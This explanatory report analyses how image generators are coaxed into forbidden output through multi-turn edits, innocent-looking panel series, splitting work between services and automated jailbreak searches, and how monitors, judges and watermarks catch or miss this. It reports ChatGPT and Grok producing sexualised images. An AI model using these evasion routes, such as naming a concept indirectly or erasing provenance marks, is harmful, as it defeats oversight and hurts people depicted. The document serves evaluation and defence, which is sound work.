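If a single edit accounts for much of the increase, tests of single edits are also useful evidence about multi-turn sessions. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Uni-SafeBench, a set of 2,939 malicious requests across seven tasks. The researchers report that the tested systems did worst on the task of editing a supplied picture, which has 229 requests. Only three systems supported all seven tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image was the only commercial one.

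Overall, Gemini's responses were safe 87.2% of the time, compared with 67.9% for the open model Tar-7B and 53.1% for BAGEL. About four-fifths of the requests ask for a text response, so these totals are a poor measure of safety in image editing. The open models never explicitly refused a request to generate a harmful picture from text.

The more useful result for multi-turn editing concerns the model that judges the edited pictures. Peng and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available model, evaluate each picture once with a short summary of what the user was trying to achieve and once without it. They then repeated both evaluations with a much larger model from the same family.

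| Judge | Unsafe edits, judged with the user's intent | Unsafe edits, judged from the picture alone |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| Larger model | 42.3% | 26.1% |

Giving the smaller judge the intent doubled the share of edits it rated unsafe. The larger judge rated more edits unsafe than the smaller one, both with and without the intent, but its share also rose when the intent was included. Either model would have flagged far fewer edits if a provider had used it as an output check and supplied only the picture.

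The higher figure may not be the right one, because a summary of a malicious request may lead a judge to see harm in a picture where the edit barely worked. Peng and colleagues mention a request to make someone look injured, which might produce only a slight change. Some harms do depend on purpose, however, such as an altered news photograph that looks ordinary to someone who has not seen the original.

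The smaller judge's ratings matched those of human annotators on 93.0% of edits when both were given the intent and on 79.9% when both had only the picture. People and models therefore reached similar conclusions from the same information, but the summary may still have influenced both. The larger judge's results also exclude a few samples that the provider's content inspection blocked, and those may have been among the most extreme.

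A user's intent is harder to summarise in a multi-turn session than in Uni-SafeBench, where every request is malicious and the researchers know its category in advance. A live service has to infer the user's purpose from messages that may each be harmless, and most of its users aren't trying to make a prohibited image.

### Tests on newer models

By late 2026, OpenAI and Google had released successors to the image generators in these multi-turn tests, Images 2.6 and Nano Banana 2.1. A more recent study by Yang and colleagues, from November 2026, tested single edits, so it does not extend the multi-turn results to newer products. It includes the same Google model that Lee and colleagues tested, and it adds 5,940 trials for each system and a control group of 200 ordinary photographs.

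The older rates may be too high or too low for current products. In Images 2.5, OpenAI began analyzing the picture and the instruction together, which should lower the rates, while better preservation of earlier changes could raise them. Repeating the same sessions on Images 2.6 and Nano Banana 2.1 could measure the combined effect.

### Why the success rates cannot share a ranking

The results for SneakyPrompt show how much a success rate depends on the test. Wang and colleagues list its rate as 57%, taken from its developers' own test on DALL·E 2. In the VisionFlow tests by Zhao and colleagues, it succeeded 12.3% of the time on one prompt set and 10.0% on the other. Comparing the 62.3% for GPT-4o in 2024 with the 31.3% for GPT-5 in UniSAFE would also be misleading, because the first comes from requests that four services had refused, mostly involving words in the picture, and the second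 from scenes the researchers designed to look ordinary enough to avoid an immediate refusal.

What counts as one attempt matters even when the requests are the same. Wang and colleagues report an average of two messages per multi-turn attempt, since they count each series separately. The attack by Zhao and colleagues used about 12 messages per target on the first prompt set, including messages that a check refused. A 30% success rate from two messages would be more worrying than the same rate from 12, because the longer attempt takes more effort and leaves more refusals for the provider to notice. Publishing the success rate after each additional message would make the two kinds of test easier to compare.

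The judge's errors distort the measured rate most, proportionally, when forbidden pictures are rare. Suppose 1,000 attempts produce 10 forbidden pictures, and the judge has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags about 10 of the other 990, so the measured rate is 1.9% instead of 1%. If the attempts had produced 300 forbidden pictures, the same judge would flag about 277 pictures in total, a measured rate of 27.7% against a true rate of 30%. The rates of around 1% in OpenAI's system cards are therefore more sensitive to small judging errors than the rates of 30% to 60% in the multi-turn studies.

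Some tests, like the one by Yang and colleagues, record only whether a service returned an image. That count overstates attack success if the service made the picture milder without saying so. Zhao and colleagues describe cases in which every message passed but the finished picture was a softened version of the target. For example, a service that bans pictures of crowned cats could accept every message but leave the crown on the table, and the image it returned would break no rule.

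An image generator can look safe because it is bad at following instructions. On the four-turn task in UniSAFE, the unfiltered open models averaged 37.4% harmful pictures, compared with 42.6% for the two commercial systems, probably because the open models followed the instructions less well. A harmless version of each session, with the same number and difficulty of edits, would test that explanation. If a model fails at the harmless edits too, its failure to produce the harmful picture is not evidence of a safeguard.

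## When no single image breaks the rules

Suppose a content policy forbids accusing a cat of theft. In one conversation, a user asks for a crown on a cushion, then a cat walking past the cushion, then the empty cushion. None of the three pictures shows a theft, so an output check that correctly judges each picture on its own would allow them all. But anyone who looks at them in order will conclude that the cat took the crown. The order matters, because the same pictures in reverse suggest that the cat brought it back.

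A check can catch the accusation only by examining the pictures together and in sequence. Adding up single-picture scores would not help, because the total is the same in both orders.

People used this technique long before image generators existed. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* cites an antisemitic children's book from 1936 in which two fairly ordinary pictures convey an accusation only when the reader compares them.

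### Building the test stories

To test whether current generators would draw such stories, the researchers collected 4,151 public posts from a political board on the anonymous forum 4chan in March 2026. Two annotators looked for posts that had at least two parts that could become separate pictures and an overall message that depended on how those parts related. They agreed that 217 posts qualified. In 64 of these, both also found a hateful or harmful message about a social group or vulnerable population. The researchers dropped nine that involved the sexualisation of minors, leaving 55. Most concern racial or religious discrimination, and five are dark distortions of children's stories.

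The researchers rewrote each story as two to five prompts, one per panel, each describing an apparently ordinary scene. They produced the 55 stories in two languages (English and Chinese) and three visual styles, which made 330 versions. They ran every version three times on five generators, or 4,950 sessions in total. If a service refused a panel, they sent the same prompt once more. A story counted as a failure if any panel was still missing, and human annotators judged whether each completed series conveyed a hateful message.

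### How often the generators completed a story

| Generator | Hateful, English series | Hateful, Chinese series | Hateful, all completed series | Hateful, all 990 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Image | 96.9% | 64.3% | 80.4% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 3 Image | 97.0% | 98.7% | 97.9% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Image | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.6% | 94.1% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 99.0% | 66.1% | 82.9% | 78.7% |
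| GPT Image 2 | 98.9% | 99.1% | 99.0% | 92.9% |

The first three columns leave out stories with a missing panel, which were 2.2% to 6.2% of sessions. The last column counts them as unsuccessful. Some panels may be missing because of technical errors, so the services may have refused even fewer stories than the failure rates suggest.

Newer generators are more likely overall to complete a hateful story, as the researchers conclude, but nearly all of the increase comes from the Chinese versions of the stories. In English, GPT Image 1.5 and GPT Image 2 had almost the same rate. The two older models often drew meaningless characters where a story needed a legible Chinese sign or speech bubble, and annotators labelled the result safe because the message was lost. Better text rendering, which an honest user would want for a comic or a shop sign, removed this accidental protection.

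The researchers designed each panel to be harmless by itself, but they report no human ratings of individual panels, so some may not have been. In some stories, the last panel includes a spoken line that may account for much of the harm. The generators' own safeguards rarely stopped these stories, but a stricter check on single images might have stopped some of them.

This problem may not show up in a provider's usual safety figures. In its Images 2.5 card, OpenAI classifies the outcome of each prompt separately, so three permitted panels that together broke a rule would count as three safe images.

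### A monitor during generation

The researchers then tested ways to detect the stories. They made a harmless counterpart of each story with the same setting and most of the same characters, so that a detector could not succeed just by noticing who appeared in the pictures. The picture tests used 969 hateful series and 990 harmless ones from the three generators that handled both languages well.

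Their first method is a conversation-level monitor that runs before each new panel. It sends all the user's prompts, including the latest, to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model that reads text and images, to check whether they convey hateful intent as a whole. If the model finds that they do, the monitor blocks the request and ends the session. In a second version, the user starts from an uploaded picture, which the monitor receives along with the prompts. Neither version examines the panels the service has generated.

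A separate model makes the decision because image generators are poor at classification. When the researchers asked Gemini 3.1 Image to classify 100 series, it often drew or edited a picture instead of returning a label. Its accuracy was 68.0%, with those responses counted as errors.

Given only the prompts, the monitor caught 107 of 110 hateful stories and wrongly blocked 2 of 110 harmless ones. The prompts give the monitor a lot of information, since they describe what each panel should show and include any words that should appear in it. However, the 110 hateful cases are 55 stories, each in two languages, so they are less varied than the count suggests.

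The recall figure also does not show how early the monitor acted. Catching a story at its last panel counts the same as catching it at the second. A user blocked at the last panel still has all the others and may be able to make the missing one elsewhere.

### Two ways to examine a finished story

A social media platform that receives a finished comic usually has no access to the prompts, so the researchers tested two detectors that use only the pictures.

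In the first, called describe-then-judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite describes the whole story in writing and then decides from that text whether the story is hateful. The description step makes the model spell out how the panels relate. It raised recall from 66.7% to 80.2% and cut the false-positive rate from 3.1% to 0.3%, compared with having the same model judge the joined panels directly.

For the second detector, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on 200 hateful and 200 harmless series. The detector receives the panels in order, writes a reason and then gives a verdict. Training raised its recall from 25.9% to 78.9%, but also raised its false-positive rate from 0.4% to 5.9%.

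| Method | Who can run it | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor, prompts only | A provider or developer with access to the conversation | 97.3% | 1.8% |
| Monitor, prompts and uploaded first picture | A provider or developer with access to the conversation | 92.6% | 0.0% |
| Describe-then-judge, panels joined into one image | Anyone with the finished series | 80.2% | 0.3% |
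| Describe-then-judge, separate panels | Anyone with the finished series | 76.6% | 0.0% |
| Trained detector, separate panels | Anyone with the finished series | 78.9% | 5.9% |

Ready-made safety tools did much worse. OpenAI's moderation tool caught 7.3% of the hateful series when the researchers joined the panels into one image, and LlavaGuard caught none. Llama Guard 4, a safety model from Meta that accepts several images at once, caught 1.4%.

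A platform also has to work out which pictures belong together and in what order. The test provided this information, but on a real platform, a user might post the panels days apart or mix them with other pictures.

### Do the methods complement each other?

The researchers describe the monitor and the later detectors as complementary. They are right about access, because a platform without the conversation cannot run the monitor but can examine the pictures. They also suggest that a provider could use a detector as a second layer behind the monitor. The benefit would depend on whether the detector catches stories that the monitor misses, but the researchers do not report recall for the two together.

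The separate results give a range. With an uploaded first picture, the monitor missed about 72 of the 969 hateful stories. Describe-then-judge missed 19.8% of the same set when it received joined panels. If the two sets of misses were independent, both would miss

0.074 × 0.198 ≈ 1.5%,

or about 14 stories, for a combined recall of 98.5%. If describe-then-judge also missed all 72, the second layer would add nothing and recall would stay at 92.6%. Both methods use Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so a stereotype that the model fails to recognise in the prompts may also escape it in the pictures. A different model in the second layer might therefore add more.

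When both picture-based detectors receive separate panels, the trained detector has higher recall and describe-then-judge raises fewer false alarms. The researchers also present this as a general trade-off, but with joined panels, describe-then-judge has higher recall and raises far fewer false alarms. If a platform received a million series, 100 of them hateful, the trained detector would catch about 79 at the measured rates and wrongly flag about 59,000 harmless series, while describe-then-judge would catch about 80 and wrongly flag about 3,000. Both would probably raise fewer false alarms in practice, because the harmless stories in the test closely resemble the hateful ones.

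The trained detector may still suit a platform that wants to run a small model on its own computers. It also held up fairly well on the 25 stories it was not trained on, with a recall of 76.7% and a false-positive rate of 7.1%.

### Harm other than hate

In *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied series of pictures that become harmful in combination. The series covered seven categories of harm, including financial crime, violence and self-harm. Most of their examples came from a pipeline that split a harmful scenario into separate visual clues and generated one picture for each. Human annotators examined pictures individually before judging the series, a step that *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* does not report.

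On a test set of 287 unsafe and 287 safe series, OpenAI's moderation tool caught 16.4% of the unsafe ones. General-purpose models caught far more, but they also raised more false alarms.

| Detector | Recall, separate pictures | False-positive rate, separate pictures | Recall, joined pictures | False-positive rate, joined pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.6% | 6.3% | 58.5% | 10.1% |
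| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.1% | 32.8% | 64.1% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1% | 18.8% | 71.4% | 9.8% |

Joining the pictures lowered recall for all three models, but in the hateful-story test it slightly raised recall for describe-then-judge. A platform would have to test both formats with its own model. The three models also helped label the data, which may have improved their scores.

Lv and colleagues trained their own detector, MiShield, which reached a recall of 92.0% with a false-positive rate of 9.8%. It sometimes inferred a crime from unrelated clues and sometimes dismissed a real threat as something ordinary. GPT-5.4 made the first kind of error when it mistook a trade between hobbyists, shown in pictures of tickets, cash and handwritten notes, for an illicit deal. A detector that looks for connections between pictures will inevitably find some accidental ones, especially when a user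 posts many pictures.

### Dividing the work between services

A user can also divide the work between services, using one to make a permitted picture and another to change it. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) found that combining models could produce harmful results, including images, more often than either model alone, even when the more capable model's outputs all stayed within its rules.

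If a user splits the steps between services, no provider has the whole sequence. Suppose two services both forbid pictures of crowned cats. The user has the first draw a cat beside a crown, then takes the picture to the second to have the crown moved onto the cat's head. The first service's output check correctly passed the picture, and a monitor reading that service's conversations would find no request to move the crown.

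The second service has a better chance of stopping the edit, because its checks can examine both the request and the finished cat picture. Splitting the work between services helps the user if the second one has weaker checks or different rules, or if the user instead runs an open model without checks on a personal computer. It also helps the user get around rules that depend on facts outside the picture. For example, if the cat's owner objected during the first conversation, the second service has no record of it.

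A series of pictures is harder to moderate because no single picture contains the whole message. If three services each drew one panel of the theft story, none of them could recognise the accusation from its own panel. Only a platform where the user posted the panels together could check the whole series.

One test of the monitor began with an uploaded picture. This is a mild version of the problem, because the service never checked a first request for that picture. The monitor's recall was 92.6% in this test, compared with 97.3% when it had every prompt. The two tests used different sets of cases, so the uploaded picture may not explain the whole difference.

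Jones and colleagues recommend testing models in combination and repeating the tests when new models come out. A useful measure would be how much the first service adds to what a user could already make with the second. If the second can draw a convincing crowned cat on its own, stricter rules at the first would achieve little.

### What provenance marks can add

When an image comes from elsewhere, a service may find a provenance mark, which records something about the image's origin. One type is signed metadata, information stored in the file with a digital signature that exposes tampering. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains the main standard for it. The other type is an invisible watermark, a faint pattern in the picture that software can detect. OpenAI adds both C2PA metadata and Google DeepMind's SynthID watermark to images from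 ChatGPT.

Metadata can link an edited picture to the one before it. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) describes how the editing service creates a new record that refers to the original picture and lists the changes. If the original also has a signed record, a third service can follow the references back through both records. If the original has no signed record, the editing service can label it as AI-generated only if the service has that information from another source.

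The C2PA format can also store much of the missing conversation, because it lets a service record the prompts and reference pictures used to make an image. A second service could then read what the user had asked the first one for, and a platform might discover that several pictures came from the same series.

OpenAI's marks contain no details about the user or the prompt, so they don't fill this gap. Leaving those details out makes sense, since few people would want their requests attached to every picture they share. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) encourages richer metadata but advises against including privacy-sensitive information.

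The remaining marks still help identify AI-made images. Another service can send a picture to OpenAI for an automated check, which can return the company that signed the metadata, the model and the time of generation. But a mark does not make an edit safe to allow. OpenAI's watermark does not show whether its model created a picture or edited an uploaded photograph, so it would be a mistake for a service to relax its rules on real people by assuming that anyone in a picture with an AI mark is invented.

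A missing mark proves even less. A screenshot can remove the metadata, and heavy cropping or compression can make the watermark undetectable. The picture may also come from an older model or one that adds no marks. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the company's public checking tool therefore gives no firm conclusion when it finds no marks. At launch, the tool covered only OpenAI's images.

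The two types of mark can compensate for each other's weaknesses, which is why the European code generally calls for both. But dividing work between services puts the watermark at particular risk. In *Editing Away the Evidence*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that routine edits with a diffusion model, which adds noise to a picture and then reconstructs it, can weaken or erase a watermark even when nobody is trying to remove it. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) cites a proof that people can also use generative AI to deliberately remove a broad class of invisible watermarks.

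A second service can help by preserving the marks it receives. Under the European code, providers should do this when their own systems transform a marked image, according to a legal summary from Mondaq. The law firm Slaughter and May points out that the code also requires providers' usage policies to ban removing marks, but that someone may remove them anyway.

A surviving mark can also point to the wrong company. If the first service's watermark survives the edit and the second service adds none, the only mark on the crowned cat would come from the service that drew the permitted picture. OpenAI warns that a mark does not show how much of an image its tools made, so investigators would need other evidence to find out who added the crown.

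## Cases in products and the duties of providers

Security companies and journalists got past the safeguards of several commercial image generators in 2026, most of them without needing a conversation. Public reports of product failures rarely include a test of whether a direct request would have produced the same final picture. Without that test, the best available clue that the conversation's history mattered is that a case took several requests that built on each other.

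### Two findings on ChatGPT

Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, reports in its advisory *OpenAI ChatGPT Content Safety Explicit Image Bypass* (2026) that ChatGPT could generate sexualised images of invented and real people. The company discovered the problem on 1 January, told OpenAI on 28 January and published the advisory on 19 February.

The conversation's history probably mattered in this case. Malwarebytes, a security software company, writes on its blog that Mindgard got from milder pictures to more explicit ones in "a few short steps". But Mindgard seems to have needed some persuasion to get even the milder pictures, so this is not a pure example of permitted requests adding up. The earlier turns may have helped by making the chat model less likely to refuse and by supplying a picture to edit. The advisory reports no attempt to get the final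 pictures directly, so the size of either effect is unknown.

OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem. According to Malwarebytes, Mindgard then changed its approach slightly and still got forbidden pictures.

In Mindgard's second finding, which the BBC reported in June, ChatGPT responded to a single prompt with graphic violence and sexualised images, although the prompt mentioned neither. A conversation-level monitor would have had no earlier turns to examine, and a check on the prompt's text would have had little to flag. The violation was visible only in the finished picture, so an output check had the best chance of catching it.

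Mindgard told the BBC that it had alerted OpenAI in May and received only an automated reply. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company said it had added safeguards against this type of prompt, but Mindgard found that further small changes still produced disturbing images. Both times, a slightly changed version of the attack still worked after OpenAI's fix. A fix that detects particular requests better than the resulting images would have this effect, but OpenAI has not published enough detail to confirm that this was the cause.

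The June case is still relevant to multi-turn attacks, because a picture built over ten turns would face the same output check.

### Grok in January and July

In July, Mindgard reported that the prompt from its June finding also worked on Grok. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) describes a video demonstration by Mindgard, but Grok repeatedly refused the prompt when Axios tried it. Mindgard said repeated attempts can eventually succeed. If so, the attack depends on retries and needs no earlier turns. Grok's developer, SpaceXAI (called xAI in earlier reports), did not respond to Axios.

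In January, users had needed even less effort to get prohibited images from Grok. They supplied photographs of real people and asked for sexualised versions. After X, the social network that hosts Grok, announced new limits, nine Reuters reporters tested the chatbot with prompts of this kind. According to Malwarebytes, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in the first round and 29 of 43 (67%) five days later. The drop is about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. Since most prompts succeeded in both rounds, an attacker would have gained little by splitting such requests over several turns.

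xAI had restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, according to Gold (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry*. Researchers at Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-made content, found that Grok sometimes answered with a written description or a toned-down picture instead of the one requested. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, found that Grok treated pornographic requests differently on X and in private chats on Grok's own website. The same chatbot therefore appeared to have different safeguards in different places, which is a reason not to assume that a test of one product applies to another.

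### White Circle's tests of OpenAI and Google models

In *RISE*, a September 2026 preprint from the AI security company White Circle, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues used automated software to search for prompts that produced forbidden images. The main comparison concerned nudity. Each prompt was a separate request with no earlier conversation, so the results also serve as a single-turn contrast to building an image step by step.

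The researchers generated three images from each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if at least one image broke the rule. In October, White Circle added results for two newer models, which EURweb reports alongside the originals. If each image had the same independent chance *q* of breaking the rule, a prompt would succeed with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)³.

The last column of the table uses this formula to estimate *q* from White Circle's published rates.

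| Model | Prompts with at least one violating image in three | Estimated rate for a single image |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 20.7% | 7.4% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 9.5% | 3.3% |
| GPT-Image-2.5-Flare | 7.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| DALL·E 3 | 13.3% | 4.6% |

Images from one prompt are unlikely to be fully independent. If a prompt that succeeds once tends to succeed every time, the single-image rate is closer to the figure in the middle column. The one-in-three rule is reasonable for a persistent user, who can ask for another picture, but it gives a higher rate than a test that generates one image per prompt.

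The headline of Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026) (in Spanish) attributes the 13% figure to ChatGPT. That rate is for DALL·E 3, an older model, and White Circle tested the models through a public programming interface. In ChatGPT, the chat model might have refused some of the requests before any image model received them.

In OpenAI's tests, the unsafe share was under 2% for both Flare and Images 2.0, the ChatGPT counterpart of GPT-Image-2. These tests covered many subjects, while White Circle's rates are for nudity alone, where OpenAI's checks are strict. The remaining gap probably has more to do with the prompts, since OpenAI ran a set of difficult ones, while White Circle's software kept searching for prompts that worked.

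The two companies also disagree about the direction of change. OpenAI found no significant difference in unsafe images between Flare and Images 2.0, but in White Circle's test Flare's rate was more than twice that of GPT-Image-2. The preprint's final stage allows 1,500 images per model, or 500 prompts. If the October rates also came from about 500 prompts each, the gap between the two OpenAI models would be about three standard errors and the gap between the two Google models about five. Chance alone would then be unlikely to explain the gaps, although many prompts share an approach and so are not fully independent.

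Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* (in German) reports two possible reasons White Circle gives for the increase. More capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or developers may have put more work into capabilities than into safeguards. White Circle has no evidence for either explanation. The first would fit the multi-turn tests, where some models probably looked safer because they were bad at editing images.

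### How far to trust the testers

Kharlapenko and colleagues defined a violation more strictly than many earlier researchers. Their annotators sorted about 1,300 images into three grades, and only the most explicit grade counted. When the team applied the same standard to earlier attack methods on DALL·E 3, SneakyPrompt and two others had no confirmed successes. On some well-defended models, NudeNet, a nudity detector common in earlier studies, caught only 4% to 8% of the violations that people had confirmed.

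However, the annotators all belonged to the research team, and they did not always agree even on explicit nudity. Their agreement on it was 0.46 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The published rates could also be too low, because the team used an automated judge to select images for human review, and any violation it missed may never have reached a reviewer. On a labelled sample from GPT-Image-2, the judge detected 71% of the violations.

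Mindgard and White Circle both have a commercial interest in showing that safeguards fail. Infobae quotes White Circle's founder, Denis Shilov, as saying that governments should require independent evaluations, which would create work for companies like his. His complaint that AI developers test their own systems and publish their own results is still fair, because OpenAI has an interest in showing that its safeguards work. The Reuters reporters had no testing service to sell, but their prompts tested only how Grok handled blunt requests.

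White Circle says it shared its results with some AI developers through mutual contacts. OpenAI and Google did not initially respond when the technology site Ars Technica asked about the findings, according to Watson. The researchers plan to release their software and some of their judging criteria, but not the prompts or strategies that worked. Other testers could then check the measurements without receiving a ready-made attack.

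### The European ban

A provider can break a promise in its content policy without breaking the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrows this gap between policy and law by adding two prohibitions to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. One covers realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material. Latvijas Banka, the central bank of Latvia, gives the starting date for both as 2 December 2026.

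The first prohibition is narrower than most content policies. It does not cover nude pictures of invented people, so White Circle's success rates do not by themselves show that a provider would break the law. Pictures of real adults in bikinis, which caused much of the outcry over Grok, also fall outside it because they do not expose intimate parts. Mindgard's February finding is closer to what the law prohibits because it included real people, but a sexualised pose would not be enough without nudity or explicit activity.

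The European Union's new Article 5(1a) makes it illegal to offer a system whose purpose is to make these images. It is also illegal to offer a system if the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and it lacks reasonable and adequate measures to prevent them reliably and to correct observed or reported misuse. The law firm Paul, Weiss distinguishes this second case from apps built for "nudifying" photographs. A general image generator can therefore fall under the ban, but one forbidden picture is not enough to prove that the provider broke the law.

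Under the AI Act, a "deployer" breaks the law by using a system in order to make the forbidden material, even if the provider's safeguards were inadequate, but not by generating it accidentally. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes, so a private user would mainly face prosecution under national criminal law, which the Act still allows.

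### Whether several turns count as foreseeable circumvention

The articles on intimate imagery refer to what the system generates and never mention turns or conversations, so a forbidden picture is still forbidden if the user asks for it in stages. It is harder to say whether a provider has to prepare for such requests.

Recital 12, which *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces in full, gives the clearest guidance: adequate safeguards must take account of "reasonably foreseeable circumvention of the preventive measures without significant technical modification". Multi-turn construction fits this description well because it takes only ordinary messages, and Wang and colleagues had published tests of it by 2024. OpenAI and Google also promote editing over many turns, so it is hard to argue that they could not foresee this use.

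A provider could still make a good argument in its defence. The recital considers safeguards adequate if they match the state of the art and "sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the forbidden output, and it sets no maximum failure rate. Suppose a set of prompts has White Circle's 7.8% success rate and each prompt succeeds independently. Someone who tried 30 of them would get at least one forbidden image with probability

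1 − 0.922³⁰ ≈ 91%.

A regulator might call that outcome reproducible. The provider could reply that few users would run an automated search to find such prompts. The provider's position would be much weaker if an ordinary user could find a route to the same outcome by chatting.

The recital's examples of safeguards include refusal training, prompt checks, output controls and abuse detection, but not conversation-level monitoring. For services that run through a platform or website, it suggests tracking and reporting misuse, but only in compliance with privacy and data protection law. A provider could use that passage to justify examining a whole conversation, but would also have to justify how much it stored.

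Reports from outside testers matter under this law because the provider must correct reported misuse, including circumvention. Once Mindgard had told OpenAI about a working route, for example, OpenAI could no longer call that route unforeseeable. A fix that stopped one version but left a close variant working might not be adequate, particularly if the provider knew about the variant. The recital allows for what is reasonable for each system, and a developer that has released a model openly may have fewer ways to correct it than a company that controls a website.

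Under a separate rule for edits, a change to an intimate image of an adult is exempt if it does not increase exposure or alter the sexual activity, so brightening an existing picture does not count as forbidden manipulation. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, credited services for refusing such neutral edits. A provider would need some record of the session to apply the exemption sensibly, because a harmless final edit would not excuse exposure that the same system had created two turns earlier.

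Recitals help courts and authorities interpret a law but are not binding on their own. Latvijas Banka notes that the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices do not cover the new bans. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, reports that violations carry the AI Act's highest tier of penalties. Providers therefore face large penalties under a standard that neither those guidelines nor any court has yet explained. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the European digital rights network EDRi, accepts that the bans concern real harms but argues that legislators rushed them and should have used the AI Act's existing review process.

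### The nearest American and British rules

American federal law puts more weight on what a person does with an image. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes the Take It Down Act of 2025 as making it a crime to publish AI-generated intimate images without the subject's consent. Gold writes more broadly that people who create such images may face fines and prison under the Act. If the offence requires publication, someone who builds an image over ten turns and keeps it private is in a different position from someone who posts it. The number of turns doesn't matter in either case, and the offence sets no standard for how well a generator must resist circumvention.

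State authorities can still investigate the company behind a generator. On 14 January, California's attorney general announced an investigation into sexually explicit material that people had made with Grok without the subjects' consent.

Under Britain's Online Safety Act, services such as X must assess the risk of illegal use, take proportionate steps to prevent users from encountering illegal intimate images, and remove them quickly once notified, according to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026). Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. Like the EU provider's duty, these duties concern the platform's systems, but they focus on what users may encounter, so they fit a picture that Grok posts publicly on X more easily than one that a chatbot shows only to the person who asked for it. A risk assessment could reasonably include multi-turn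 construction, but the duties as the Oxford comment describes them do not specify it.

The law also limits how thoroughly anyone can test these safeguards. The legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn told PBS that American law on illegal imagery has no exception for research or testing, so developers cannot try everything a malicious user would. The EU regulation allows testing against child sexual abuse material where national law provides a defence. It has no matching exception for intimate images of adults, so anyone repeating Mindgard's work on real people in the EU would be safest using volunteers who had given explicit consent.

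## Defences that follow the whole conversation

To catch "now put that on its head", a defence has to use earlier parts of the conversation to work out that the user means the crown and the cat. It can do this most directly by checking the prompt that the service assembles from the user's messages.

### Checking the combined request

Zhao and colleagues propose a memory scanner, a text filter that runs between the memory and the image model. It checks the conversation after the service has combined the turns. If it flags the combined text, the service rejects the newest request.

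The text the scanner receives depends on the type of memory. With a full transcript, the scanner for the cat conversation receives all three messages and must identify "that" as the crown and "its" as the cat's. With a summary, it may receive one sentence about a tabby cat on a velvet cushion wearing a gold crown, which is much easier to judge. With a retrieval system, it receives only the earlier messages the search found. If the search misses the message about the cat, the scanner has nothing to flag, but a separate image model that works only from text doesn't receive that message either.

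That protection disappears when the service also sends the previous picture. The text may then mention only a crown and a head, while the cat is in the picture. The service would need to combine the scanner with a check that analyses the picture and the instruction together.

A combined-request check can also fail when it has the full transcript, because a user can describe a concept without naming it. For example, a user can ask for a gold ring with points around the top and never write the word "crown". Zhao and colleagues give this as a likely reason why their scanner misses attacks. The memory may store every part of the description without combining the parts into the concept.

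### Describing the picture before drawing it

In Think-Twice prompting, a defence from Wang and colleagues, the model describes the image it is about to make and decides whether it is safe before drawing it. For the cat conversation, the description would have to say where the gold ring with points goes. A model that understood what the ring was might also call it a crown, so the safety judgement could use a word that was missing from the transcript.

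Wang and colleagues tested three versions of the instruction on 40 series of edits that had succeeded against all four commercial services in their study. They added the instruction to the end of the user's message because they couldn't change the services' system prompts, the standing instructions that a provider gives its model. The table shows the share of the 40 attacks that each version stopped.

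| Added instruction | GPT-4V | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the image | 3% | 0% | 55% | 48% | 26% |
| Judge whether it is safe | 90% | 95% | 93% | 98% | 94% |
| Describe it and judge it | 93% | 98% | 98% | 100% | 97% |

The safety judgement accounts for nearly all the benefit. Adding the description stopped about five more attacks across 160 trials, a difference that could be due to chance.

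The test has no proper baseline. The researchers list the undefended services as stopping 0% of the attacks, but that is because they chose only attacks that had already succeeded. Image generators vary from one run to the next, so some of the 40 attacks might have failed on a second try with no defence. The description-only results are a rough substitute for a baseline. On the two OpenAI models, only one of 80 attacks failed with that instruction, so successful attacks there usually worked again. On the Gemini models, 41 of 80 failed, but it is impossible to tell how many of those failures the description caused without repeating the attacks undefended.

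Forty cases are also too few to establish a rate close to 100%. Even with Gemini 1.5 Pro's perfect score, the true failure rate could be about 7%. Most of the researchers' test material involved words in the picture, such as slogans, and a description of a slogan is likely to spell out the forbidden text. A forbidden arrangement of objects may be harder to recognise from a description.

The test included no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. The attacks were also fixed before the defence existed. A real user could respond to a refusal, or try to influence the description, because the model that writes it also reads the user's messages. The newer models that replaced these services may describe and judge pictures better, but they can also draw more of what users ask for. The result supports trying the method on current systems, but it is weak evidence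 that the method would stop 97% of attacks on them.

### Tests against an attack that responds to refusals

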